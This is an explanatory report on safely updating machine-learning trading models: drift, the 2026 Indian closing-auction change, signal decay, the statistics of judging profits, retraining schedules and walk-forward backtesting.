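# Safely updating learned models in live trading: shadow tests, gradual rollout, A/B comparison and detecting degradation

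## How a learned model trades, and what an update changes

A learned trading model is a program that estimates something useful to a trader, usually a future price, from patterns in past data instead of rules that a person wrote. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms use these models to pick investments, quote prices to other traders and carry out large orders. Markets change, and a model trained on last year's data tends to lose accuracy, so firms keep updating their models. An error in a new version can lose money in minutes. In 2012, a faulty software release cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. A version that is only slightly worse than its predecessor can lose money for months before anyone can tell the losses from bad luck.

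The live model is the version whose outputs currently produce real orders. A candidate is a new or retrained version proposed as its replacement; much of the literature calls it a "challenger".

### From market data to profit or loss

Suppose a share trades at about $100.00. The exchange sends the firm its order book, which lists the waiting buy and sell orders at each price. The highest bid is $99.99 and the lowest offer is $100.01. The firm's software turns this market data into features, the model's numerical inputs, such as the price trend over the past ten seconds or the surplus of waiting buyers over waiting sellers. The model combines the features using its weights, numbers that were adjusted in training until the outputs came close to known past outcomes. It forecasts that the price will rise over the next half hour by 8 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), or 8 cents.

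A separate rule converts the forecast into a target position of 5,000 shares. The firm already holds 2,000, so the system creates an order to buy 3,000. Before leaving the firm, the order must pass the pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that block an order if, for instance, it is too large or its price is too far from the market. This order passes. At the exchange, only 1,000 shares are on offer at $100.01, and the other 2,000 cost $100.02 each. The order therefore gets two fills, where a fill is the execution of all or part of an order.

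The firm has paid $50 more than the shares would have cost at $100.00, the midpoint between bid and offer when the system decided to trade. This difference between the price at the decision and the price obtained is called slippage, and here it is about 1.7 basis points. The ordinary gap between midpoint and offer accounts for $30 of the $50. The other $20 is market impact, the price movement that a trader's own orders cause, because the firm bought every share offered at $100.01 and had to buy the rest at $100.02. Half an hour later the midpoint is $100.06, and the firm sells the 3,000 shares at the bid of $100.05, for a profit of $100 before fees. The forecast implied a gain of $240, but the rise in the midpoint was worth only $180, and trading costs took $80 of that.

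Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, put the same accounting into a general formula:

net return = (holdings × asset returns) − fees − spread − impact − delay − financing − venue costs

"Holdings" here means what the firm owns after its fills, which may differ from the model's target. Financing is the cost of borrowing money or shares, and venue costs are charges peculiar to one kind of market, such as funding payments on some crypto contracts. A good forecast can fail to make money at any step. It may lead to so much trading that costs exceed the gains, require borrowing shares that nobody will lend, or produce an order that fills only after the predicted move is over.

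Real systems contain several learned models. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body run by market firms, describes an invented but realistic currency dealer. A language model condenses news and central bank statements into signals. Because it is slow, the dealer keeps it several steps away from any price a client sees. A second layer of models forecasts prices and client interest, measures the dealer's risk and estimates market impact. Their outputs go to pricing and execution algorithms, some of which use reinforcement learning, a method that finds profitable actions by trial and error. Limits on position, size and price come last, outside the learned part of the system. An update to any one model therefore affects everything downstream of it except the limits, which don't change. The limits cap the size of a mistake, but a stream of small, badly chosen orders can stay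 within them.

How much control the model has over the order also matters. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes a simple program that sends a buy order whenever it predicts a higher price one second from now. The prediction can come from a rule that traders agreed on, such as "up more than 1% in the past ten seconds", or from a statistical model with 1,000 features, but the line of code that sends the order is the same. With reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies only a set of possible actions and does not know in advance which one the model will select in a given market.

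### Investing, market making and execution

An investment model determines what to own. In *RAVEN*, He, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe one that some of them built at a Shanghai asset manager. It takes a window of past prices, volumes and other features and predicts the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price H periods ahead to today's, which is the return on a position that the firm opens now and closes H periods later. A market-making model helps a firm quote a price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell, and earn the difference. It forecasts very short-term price moves so that the firm can avoid trading with people who know more than it does. An execution model takes an order that someone else has already decided on, often a large one from a pension fund, and works out when, where and in what pieces to trade it.

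The figures below are rough orders of magnitude, and firms differ widely.

| Model | Typical holding period | Decisions a day | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Days to months | One or a few per asset, so tens to thousands | At the end of the holding period |
| Market making | Under a second to hours | Thousands to millions of quotes | Seconds to minutes after each fill |
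| Execution | None of its own; an order takes minutes to a day | Hundreds to many thousands of order pieces | When the order is complete |

The last column is the label delay, the time between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right. It largely determines how soon a firm can learn anything about an update. If an investment model holds each position for 20 trading days, a year contains only about twelve non-overlapping holding periods, however many shares the model covers. A market maker may collect tens of thousands of fills in a morning, although fills in the same minute mostly share the same market move and so provide less information than independent ones would. A firm can usually detect a badly broken market-making model the same day, but it may not detect a modest flaw in an investment model within a year.

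### How widely firms use learned models

The newest figures are the least specific to trading. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 British financial firms of all kinds for an October 2026 report and found that 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, and at most 9% expected to use them within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades.

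That low figure covers agents and is little guide to the use of forecasting models, which have been part of trading systems for much longer. In 2022 the AFM questioned a sample of Dutch high-frequency firms, which trade very fast with their own money. At these firms, 80 to 100% of the algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component, though the regulator warned that the sample does not represent high-frequency trading in general. Almost all the models used supervised learning, in which training adjusts a model's weights to match known past outcomes. They forecast prices from hundreds or thousands of features, mostly variations on the recent state of the order book. None of the firms used reinforcement learning in practice, though most thought it promising.

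Based on that earlier study, the AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) calls machine learning widespread in algorithmic trading. It also describes self-learning models in both market making and execution, but reports that fully autonomous trading agents are not widespread. Similarly, FMSB reports that its members most commonly use machine learning as a small module inside a larger system, such as a volume forecast that feeds an otherwise conventional execution algorithm.

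Surveys probably disagree partly because of how they word their questions. The AFM noticed that a firm might answer "no" when asked if it uses machine learning in trading, but "yes" when asked if its algorithms rely on a price or volatility figure set by any machine-learning output. Either way, the typical update replaces a forecasting part inside an otherwise hand-written system.

### What an update can change

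Firms update their models because markets are non-stationary, meaning their statistical properties change over time. He and colleagues show this for one Chinese share. Fast fluctuations dominated its returns in 2020, slower ones in 2021 and 2022, and fast ones again by late 2023, whereas road traffic data kept the same daily rhythm throughout. For a live model, such changes appear as data drift or concept drift. Data drift is a change in the data the model receives, as when daily price swings double. Concept drift is a change in the relation between that data and what the model predicts, as when a surplus of waiting buyers no longer precedes a price rise.

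The most routine response is to retrain, which keeps the design and computes new weights from newer data. The firms in the AFM's sample did this regularly, and the regulator pointed out that new weights can change how an algorithm behaves. A firm can also change the training window, the stretch of history the model learns from. Cutting it from five years to one helps the model reflect new conditions sooner but leaves it less data to learn from. Adding features gives the model new information. A new data feed may supply the same features from another source, with slightly different timestamps or gaps, so the inputs change even though nobody has changed the model. A new architecture changes the model's mathematical form, for instance from a linear regression to a neural network.

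Other updates change how the firm acts on the forecast but not the forecast itself. The decision threshold is the forecast at which the system starts to trade. Position sizing sets how much it buys for a forecast of a given strength, and execution logic sets the type, timing and destination of the orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, lists most of these among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again. The list also includes retraining, new decision rules, new data feeds and altered risk controls. European rules use the term "material change" for a change large enough to require new testing and approval.

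A retrained model often produces nearly the same forecasts as before, but even small changes in forecasts can change orders a great deal, which is why it makes sense to treat retraining like a rewrite of the decision rules. Suppose a firm buys $1 million of any share whose forecast return over the next hour exceeds 5 basis points, the cost of buying and later selling. It retrains its model, and the forecasts for ten shares, in basis points, are as follows.

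| Share | Live model | Candidate | Live order | Candidate order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.8 | Buy | Buy |
| B | 6.1 | 6.3 | Buy | Buy |
| C | 5.4 | 4.9 | Buy | None |
| D | 5.2 | 4.8 | Buy | None |
| E | 5.1 | 4.7 | Buy | None |
| F | 4.9 | 5.3 | None | Buy |
| G | 4.8 | 5.2 | None | Buy |
| H | 4.6 | 5.1 | None | Buy |
| I | 3.0 | 2.8 | None | None |
| J | 1.0 | 1.1 | None | None |

Retraining moved no forecast by more than half a basis point, and the old and new forecasts have a correlation of 0.98. Both models buy five of the ten shares, but only A and B are in both portfolios, so six of the ten decisions have flipped. If the firm had sized its positions in proportion to the forecasts, with no threshold, the same retraining would have shifted only about 7% of its holdings.

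The flipped trades are all marginal, so they barely affect expected profit. Even if the live model's forecasts are exactly right, the candidate's choices lower it by only $140 an hour. But a single share can easily move 50 basis points in an hour, or $5,000 on each position. If the shares move independently, chance alone will typically put the two portfolios about $12,000 apart. The update therefore looks trivial if one compares only the forecasts, yet it can produce a large gap in the next hour's profits that is almost no evidence of which model is better.

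### From candidate to live model

The usual yardstick for a model's results over a longer period is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns

The risk-free rate is what the money would have earned in a safe asset such as short-term government debt, and the standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average. Firms usually state the ratio per year. A strategy that earns 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 0.8%, has a daily ratio of 0.0625. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives about 1.0, provided that one day's return does not help predict the next. As Zhu and Cai point out, published Sharpe ratios differ in their cost assumptions, borrowing, choice of assets and the number of models the researchers tried first. The ratio is therefore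 safest for comparing two versions that one firm measured in the same way.

When He and colleagues described RAVEN, strategies based on it had beaten the existing production model by more than 10% in cumulative return on past data, and the system was in the last stage before going online. Such a test on past data, called a backtest, shows whether a candidate model would have made money in past markets. A shadow test usually comes next. The firm runs the candidate on live data and discards or only records the orders it would have sent, to see whether it still works on data that nobody had when they built it. In a gradual rollout, the candidate sends real orders in small, limited amounts that rise in steps, which shows what fills, slippage and market impact it gets. An A/B comparison randomly assigns comparable orders, instruments or periods to the old and new models to test whether the new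 one is better and not just luckier. Monitoring then checks whether the new model keeps working as markets drift. If it doesn't, how quickly the firm can get out depends on its kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more, and on rollback, the return from a new version to an earlier one.

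## Why markets make updates hard to judge

A firm judges an update by comparing the candidate model's results with the live model's, or this quarter's results with last quarter's. These comparisons are usually hard because the market changes during the period being compared, the models' own trades affect the market, and profits are not large compared with the luck in them.

### How markets change

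A forecasting model learns from past pairs of inputs, x, and outcomes, y. The probability of a given pair has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), how often each input occurs, and concept drift is a change in P(y | x), how likely each outcome is for a given input.

Suppose a model's only input is the surplus of waiting buyers over waiting sellers, on a scale from −1 to 1. In its training data, the price moved over the next minute by an average of 2 basis points times the surplus. If the typical surplus then grows from 0.2 to 0.6, that is data drift. The typical forecast triples from 0.4 to 1.2 basis points and the firm trades more, but the forecasts are still right. Under concept drift, the distribution of surpluses stays the same, but the price now moves by an average of only 0.5 basis points times the surplus. A forecast of 1.2 basis points then precedes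 an average move of 0.3, which may not cover the cost of trading. A firm can find data drift by running drift detectors on incoming inputs. It can find concept drift only from outcomes, so the label delay limits how soon it can notice.

Some market changes reverse. Markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods, and days when options expire or index funds rebalance have their own patterns. The Chinese share described earlier went from fast fluctuations to slow ones and back within four years. A candidate trained on two calm years can outperform the live model while the calm lasts, then do worse than it when turbulence returns. Even a fair comparison during the calm period doesn't show which model will do better in other conditions.

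Exchanges and regulators also change the rules of trading, and they usually publish the details months ahead. The firm then knows exactly when its data will change, unlike with other kinds of drift. But it has no data from trading under the new rules until they take effect, so it cannot backtest a candidate model under those rules beforehand.

### India's closing auction

Indian trading firms faced this problem in 2026. Until that August, a share's official closing price was the average price of its trades in the last half hour of trading, from 3:00 to 3:30 pm, weighted by the number of shares in each trade. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), then replaced the average with an auction for every share on which futures or options are traded. Funds use the closing price to value their holdings, and it also determined how much expiring futures and options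 paid out.

SEBI's January circular, *Introduction of Closing Auction Session (CAS) in the Equity Cash Segment* (2026; reprinted in full by TaxGuru, 2026), set out the procedure. From 3 August, ordinary trading in these shares stopped at 3:15, and the exchange took the average price since 3:00 as a reference. From 3:20, traders entered orders priced within 3% of it, until the session closed at a random moment between 3:28 and 3:30. The exchange then matched the orders at the single price at which the most shares could change hands. If several prices tied, it chose the one that left the fewest shares unmatched, and if there was still a tie, the one closest to the reference.

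A small order can move such a price a long way. Suppose the reference is 100 rupees, and sellers offer 2,000 shares at 100, 2,000 at 101 and 2,000 at 102. An index fund must buy 3,000 shares at any price. Only 2,000 shares would trade at 100, but all 3,000 would trade at 101, so the share closes at 101. If a second fund also orders 2,000 shares at any price, the close rises to 102. Under the old method, if 100,000 shares had traded at 100 during the half hour, buying another 2,000 at 102 would have raised the close only to 100.04.

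On the first day of the new auction, the Nifty 50, an index of shares on the National Stock Exchange (NSE), closed up 1.6% at 24,774.30. The Sensex, an index of 30 shares on the rival exchange BSE, rose only 0.7%, as VCCircle's *Nifty, Sensex diverge following launch of new auction mechanism* (2026) reported. The two normally move together, and nearly all of the difference arose in the auction. According to the news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026), the Nifty stood at 24,589 when ordinary trading stopped, a gain of about 0.8%. The auction added another 185 points.

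Each exchange held its own auction, and FIA (2025), a trade body for the futures industry, had warned SEBI that this could produce two different closing prices. Unnamed dealers quoted in *NSE clarifies Closing Auction Session (CAS) worked as intended*, a post on a traders' forum, said that few institutions were selling at the NSE, so funds that had to buy paid what proprietary trading desks asked. Large investors mostly ignored the BSE auction. On the second day, it handled about 94 million rupees of trades, compared with 15.4 billion at the NSE, according to The Pioneer's *Markets snap 4-day rally amid new closing auction session* (2026).

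The closing price in a learned model's data was now a different quantity under the same name. Under the old rules, two-thirds of the averaging period was over by 3:20, so the close could no longer move much. Under the new rules, it could still change until the auction ended. The inputs changed too, since many models use the price change since the previous close. On the second day, the Nifty traded below its first-day close throughout, so that input would have indicated a falling market. But an analyst quoted by The Pioneer said that prices were drifting back to the levels of ordinary trading.

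Firms had plenty of notice of India's new closing auction, and NSE (2026) scheduled a mock trading session before the launch. A mock session lets firms check that their software can handle a new timetable, but it can't show how other traders will behave with real money. Average daily options turnover fell 20% in August, and some algorithmic traders cut their activity by 35 to 40%, according to Business Standard's *India's new closing auction pushes options traders to smaller bets* (2026). A firm that replaced a model on 3 August and compared its profits with July's could not have separated the model's effect from that of the market change.

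SEBI announced a review in September and received 20,000 suggestions (VCCircle, *SEBI to partly reverse derivative settlement rules after pushback*, 2026). The NSE's chief, Ashishkumar Chauhan, said traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking SEBI to change the auction (Lai, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*, 9 October 2026). *Improved closing auction* (2026), a Business Standard editorial, partly supports his blaming the algorithms. It says they entered and cancelled orders during the session, which made the provisional closing prices swing wildly. Models trained on the old close had no examples of this.

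Chauhan's advice was hard to follow, however, because the market had held fewer than 50 auctions by then and Nifty options had gone through only about ten weekly expiries. Retraining also could not add the sellers that the auction lacked. The auction accounted for about 1% of the day's share trading, compared with 12% on the New York Stock Exchange and 10% on Nasdaq. On the day that the index provider MSCI adjusted its indices, the figure rose to 22%, so a model also had to learn a second, much busier kind of auction from very few examples.

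Six days later SEBI changed the rules again. From 7 December, ordinary trading runs until 3:30 and a ten-minute auction follows. The auction still sets the closing price, but expiring futures and options go back to settling on the average price from 3:00 to 3:30, according to IANS's *SEBI's revised closing-auction rules to reshape F&O trading from Dec 7* (2026). How unfilled orders carry over into the auction will also change in February 2027, according to IANS's *SEBI revises closing auction timings, retains 30-minute VWAP for expiry-day settlement* (2026).

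A rule such as "train on the latest year" therefore suits neither a model of option payouts on expiry day nor a model of the closing price. For the payout model, data from before August 2026 are more relevant than data from the four months after it. The older data are of little use for the closing-price model, and even the recent auctions took place at a different time of day and gave traders more reason to push the price, because option payouts depended on it.

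### Profitable models change the market

A market can also change because a model works. If a signal correctly identifies underpriced shares, the traders who use it buy them, prices rise sooner, and less profit remains for later traders.

R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this effect in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), using 97 characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns. For each one, they simulated a portfolio that bought the shares with the highest predicted returns and sold short (borrowed and sold) those with the lowest. Compared with the period covered by the original paper's data, average returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

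The gap helps to separate the effect of luck from the effect of people trading on the research. Few investors know of a predictor before publication, so the first drop mostly reflects luck, because researchers tend to publish the patterns that happened to look strongest in their data. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the upper limit for this effect, since some investors may have learned of the results early. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to people trading on the published research. A predictor that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned 7.4% in the gap and 4.2% after publication. Returns held up better among shares that are risky or hard to trade, as one would expect if competition was reducing the profits.

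These were simulated portfolios built on public signals. Trading firms keep their signals secret, which should slow the decay, but rivals with the same data and similar methods can find the same patterns. Researchers also disagree about how many published predictors were real. Zhu and Cai describe one large replication in which most of 452 predictors failed conventional significance tests, and another that reproduced almost all of 319. The studies differed in their definitions, samples and thresholds. If the more sceptical study is right, a firm should expect even a secret signal to lose much of its backtested return as soon as it goes live.

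There is little evidence on newer learned models. Zhu and Cai cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues suggesting that hedge funds labelled as AI users can lose their early advantage as the technology spreads. The review found few audited live trading records that could confirm or refute this.

Crowding can also cause sudden losses. In the second week of August 2007, several successful quantitative hedge funds lost heavily within days, although the stock market as a whole moved fairly little. Because the funds' holdings were secret, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of a similar kind. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The simulation lost 1.2%, 2.8% and 2.9% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.9% on 10 August. A fund that had borrowed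 to make its positions four times as large would have lost about a quarter of its capital in the first three days.

Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then cut their positions too, which moved prices further, and prices recovered when the selling stopped. This explanation fits the losses and quick rebound, though Khandani and Lo could not check it against the funds' own trades. Their simulation also shows a long decline beforehand, with the average daily return before costs falling from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. This decline gave funds a reason to borrow more to keep up their profits.

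A firm that released a sound new model on 6 August 2007 would have had good reason to roll it back on the 9th, and would then have missed the rebound on the 10th.

A model's own orders also enter the data the firm later uses to retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such feedback. In its theory, each model produces its own distribution of data, and retraining fits the next model to the data the current one produced. If the data respond weakly enough to a change of model, repeated retraining settles on a model that best fits the data it produces. Another model might still do better on the data that it would produce.

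A simple example shows how this can go wrong in trading. Suppose a signal precedes a genuine rise of 10 basis points, and the firm buys more when the forecast is higher. Each basis point of forecast adds half a basis point of market impact, so:

recorded rise = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

The first model forecasts a rise of 10 basis points, but once it trades, the recorded rise is 15 because the firm's own buying pushes the price up. The retrained model therefore forecasts 15 and buys more, which produces a rise of 17.5. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 20. By then they match the outcomes almost perfectly, but half of the predicted move is the firm's own market impact. The firm can't keep that half as profit, because its selling pushes the price back down. If each basis point of forecast added more than one basis point of impact, the forecasts would grow until a position limit stopped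 the buying.

The firm's buying can also make a good signal look weak. If it lifts the price before the measured period begins, the recorded rise is smaller. This feedback is negligible for small orders in heavily traded shares and strongest for large orders in thinly traded ones. Where it is strong, a candidate model learns from prices that its predecessor's trades helped set, and those trades stop when the candidate takes over.

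### Weak signals and short histories

Even in a market that never changed, a firm would often need years to tell skill from luck. The usual yardstick is the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. Suppose a strategy's annual return above the risk-free rate has a true average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and that one year's return does not help predict the next. The standard error of the average over T years is σ ÷ √T, so the expected t-statistic is:

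t = μ ÷ (σ ÷ √T) = (μ ÷ σ) × √T = Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers conventionally look for a t of about 2, because a worthless strategy produces a t above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. With a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the expected t reaches 2 when √T = 2, after four years.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Time until the expected t is 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
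| 6 | About 28 trading days |

Few investment strategies come near a ratio of 6, but a market maker with thousands of small, fairly independent trades a day may reach it.

Using daily instead of annual returns does not shorten the wait. A year then supplies 252 observations instead of one, but the average return is 252 times smaller while the standard deviation is only about 16 times smaller (the square root of 252). This lower ratio of return to standard deviation offsets the benefit of the extra observations. Daily data help a firm measure the strategy's risk more precisely, but not its average profit.

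Four years is also often not enough. The measured t varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has only an even chance of reaching a t of 2 by then. An 80% chance takes about eight years. After one year, the same strategy has a 16% chance of having earned less than the risk-free rate, and a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of zero has a 16% chance of showing one above 1. Detection delays and sample sizes for comparing two models need separate calculations, which later sections give.

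Using more history reduces the effect of chance, but older data may describe a market that no longer exists. Suppose a strategy's returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year, and for eight years its true average return was 10% a year above the risk-free rate. Then rivals copied it, and for the last two years the true average has been 2%. Over all ten years, the firm can expect to measure an average of 8.4%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and a t-statistic of about 2.7. That result looks convincing, but it mostly reflects conditions that have ended. Using only the last two years, the firm can expect to measure the correct 2%, but the standard error is 7.1 points, so it could easily measure a gain of 9% or a loss of 5%. When both chance and outdated data are counted, each estimate typically misses the current average by about 7 points.

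If a strategy's edge decays steadily, waiting may never produce enough evidence. Suppose its Sharpe ratio starts at 1 and halves every two years while its volatility stays constant. The expected t-statistic is the average Sharpe ratio so far multiplied by the square root of the years elapsed. It is 1.02 after two years, peaks at 1.08 after about three and a half, and falls to 0.88 after ten. To reach an expected t-statistic of 2 at any point, the strategy would have to start with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.85.

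## When to retrain, and what tests on past data can show

A firm can rarely tell from profits soon enough that a model has gone stale, so it needs a rule for retraining that does not require proof. It then has to judge the retrained model before trading real money with it, and most of the evidence at that stage comes from past data.

### Calendar, alarm or cost

The simplest rule is a calendar, under which the firm retrains every night, week or month. The right interval depends on how fast the model goes stale and on the cost of replacing it, which includes computing, testing, approval and the trades that move the firm from the old model's positions to the new one's. Suppose each replacement costs c dollars, and the model's daily profit falls by d dollars for every day since its last training. With an interval of n days:

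average cost per day = c ÷ n + d × n ÷ 2

The average daily cost of retraining every n trading days is lowest when n = √(2c ÷ d), where c is the cost of each retraining and d is the amount by which daily losses grow each day as the model ages. If c is $20,000 and d is $100, the best interval is 20 trading days. If the market starts to change four times as fast, the best interval falls to 10 days, and a firm that keeps retraining every 20 days loses an extra $1,000 a day. A firm that installs every retrained model on schedule will also install some bad versions. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (Dutta, 2026) replayed 48 weeks of crypto futures data and got better forecasts by installing only the retrained models that had beaten the live model on the following week's data.

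A firm can instead retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm, so that it retrains more often when the data change faster. But a detector only tests whether the data have changed, and even when they have, retraining may not be worth its cost.

A third approach compares costs directly. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) proposes retraining when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. A firm that can only estimate the chance that its model is stale can use a simpler version:

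retrain if chance of staleness > cost of needless retraining ÷ (cost of needless retraining + cost of keeping a stale model)

If a needless retraining costs $5,000 and keeping a stale model costs $20,000, the firm should retrain once the chance of staleness passes 20%. But looking only one period ahead can be misleading, because the gains from a fresh model last for weeks. In the calendar example, the loss from waiting one more day doesn't reach $20,000 until day 200, ten times the best interval. The firm has to spread the cost of retraining over the new model's expected life before comparing it with the loss from waiting.

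Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, avoid this problem by adding up costs over the firm's whole planning period:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by what the firm would lose in a period if every prediction were wrong. Their method fits a simple regression to the records of a few past models, then uses it to forecast how accurate each model will be in each future period, including models not yet trained. From these forecasts it estimates a range of possible total costs with and without retraining now. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost, a bad but plausible case, is lower with retraining.

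Regol and colleagues tested this method on seven classification datasets, and it had the lowest cost on six. On the seventh, a flight delay dataset, it narrowly lost to CARA, a method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) that also weighs staleness against the cost of retraining. The results for predicting whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall show why drift alarms do poorly. "Hindsight" is the best schedule possible if every model's future accuracy were already known, and ADWIN is a widely used drift detector.

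| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Regol and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

The alarm triggered one retraining on average regardless of what retraining cost, which was too many when the cost was high and too few when it was low. None of the seven datasets came from trading. The method needs reliable measurements of past accuracy, so it probably suits a market-making model with thousands of outcomes a day better than an investment model with twelve independent holding periods a year.

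### When new data justify a new model

A new data source raises a different problem, because the history that trained the live model lacks the new features. A candidate that uses them has to start from a small dataset, and may do worse than the live model at first even if it would eventually do better. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, work out when an organisation should switch to such a candidate, discard it or keep collecting data. If it switches after t of the T periods in its plan, and ignores money already spent:

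value of switching = (T − t) × (G(t) − c) − s

G(t) is the extra profit per period from a candidate trained on t periods of data, c is the running cost of the new data, and s is the one-off cost of switching. In the main analysis, G(t) rises quickly at first and then levels off.

Suppose a firm plans over 500 trading days, and the candidate's daily advantage in dollars after t days is 2,000 − 10,000 ÷ √t. The candidate catches up with the live model after 25 days. The best time to switch is day 136, when the advantage is about $1,140 a day, because switching earlier would lock in a weaker model and switching later would leave fewer days to profit from it. If the data feed costs $500 a day and switching costs $50,000, the project earns about $116,000 overall. If the feed costs $800 a day, the project loses about $34,000, so the firm should never start. Day 136 is still the best day to switch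 at that price because the firm pays for the feed on all 500 days regardless of when it switches. A firm that had already paid $800 a day for 136 days should still switch, since the candidate would earn about $75,000 more over the remaining days than the feed and the switch would cost.

Digalakis and colleagues tested several decision rules on 705,302 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. The existing model predicted defaults from seven features, and the candidate used 29. They evaluated the candidate at eight points, from 500 loans to 127,500, and repeated this on 30 samples in each of two settings. A rule based only on current results sometimes discarded the candidate early, when the estimates were noisy and often negative. Evaluating the candidate once, at the fourth point, worked well in the setting where that was the right time to switch, but poorly in the one where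 the right time was the sixth point. The most reliable rule extrapolated the candidate's recent improvement, with an allowance for error, and came close to the best achievable value in both settings.

A trading firm could reasonably borrow the idea of deciding in advance how much data a candidate gets before anyone may reject it. The timing applies less well to trading, because default rates in the loan data stayed between 19% and 21.5% a year, whereas a trading signal may fade while the firm is still collecting data on it. Waiting can therefore do more harm than the formula implies.

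### How much history to train on

Every retraining also involves a choice of training window, which has to balance outdated data against noisy estimates. If the true effect of a signal drifts steadily, an average over the last n months describes the market as it was about n ÷ 2 months ago, so:

(typical error)² = (monthly drift × n ÷ 2)² + (noise in one month's estimate)² ÷ n

Suppose the effect drifts by 0.1 basis points a month, and an estimate of it from one month of data has a typical error of 4 basis points.

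| Training window | Error from outdated data | Error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.15 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 15 months | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 60 months | 3.00 | 0.52 | 3.04 |

The best window is the cube root of 2 × noise² ÷ drift², or about 15 months here. It would be a quarter as long if the drift were eight times as fast, and four times as long if the noise were eight times as large. This is why a market maker with precise measurements can train on days or weeks of data, while an investment model based on a weak monthly effect may need years of it, even though the market changes considerably in that time.

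Different parts of one system can also need different windows. *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* (2016) suggests that 50 years of data might suit an estimate of the best mix of two standard portfolios, while one year at most might be best for estimating the return of a single share. The formula assumes gradual drift, so after a sudden change on a known date, such as the start of India's closing auction, the firm may do better to begin the window at that date.

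In practice nobody knows the rate of drift, so firms try several windows on past data and keep the one that did best.

### Walk-forward tests

The usual way to test a training window or a retraining schedule is a walk-forward test, which replays history in order. Suppose a firm wants to test monthly retraining on a two-year window, using 2024 and 2025 as the test period. It trains a model on data from January 2022 to December 2023, holding back the last part of that window to choose the model's settings. It then freezes the model and simulates the trades for January 2024 with realistic costs. Next it moves the window forward by a month, retrains, simulates February, and so on. After 24 rounds it joins the test months into a single record, in which every forecast came from a model trained only on earlier data. Dutta's replay also moved forward through time, retraining each model about every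 four weeks with 21 days of data for training and seven for validation. It used each outcome only after its five-minute label delay had passed.

The record measures the whole procedure of retraining each month, but it provides little evidence about the model from the final round, which the firm now wants to install, because that model has no test month of its own. The simulation should also subtract the cost of the trades that each change of model causes, or frequent retraining will look cheaper than it is.

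A common alternative in machine learning is to test on randomly chosen parts of the data. In trading, this can mean training a model on 2025 data and testing it on 2024 data. Walk-forward tests prevent this, but future information can still leak in.

Overlapping labels are one way that information from the test period can leak into training. If a model predicts returns over the next 20 trading days, the label for 29 December 2023 depends on prices up to 30 January 2024. Training on this example gives the model information about January, the month on which the firm will test it. The firm should therefore leave out every example whose label was incomplete at the end of 2023, which here means all of December's. A live system couldn't train on these examples on 29 December either, because their labels wouldn't exist yet.

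Revised data are harder to deal with because companies restate their earnings, statistical agencies revise their figures, and many databases keep only the latest version. Le Grice (2026), in *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, delayed quarterly company accounts by 63 trading days, monthly economic figures by 21, weekly jobless claims by five, and news and search data by one. Delays like these stop a model from using a figure before its publication, but they don't recover the number traders originally saw. For that, a firm needs a point-in-time database, which stores every version with its release date.

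Such errors can account for an entire result. Zhu and Cai cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which correcting a look-ahead error eliminated the excess return of a well-known machine-learning strategy. They also describe evidence that language models can recall financial facts from their training text, which can be mistaken for forecasting. A backtest of a model that reads news therefore avoids this problem only for dates after the model's training text ends.

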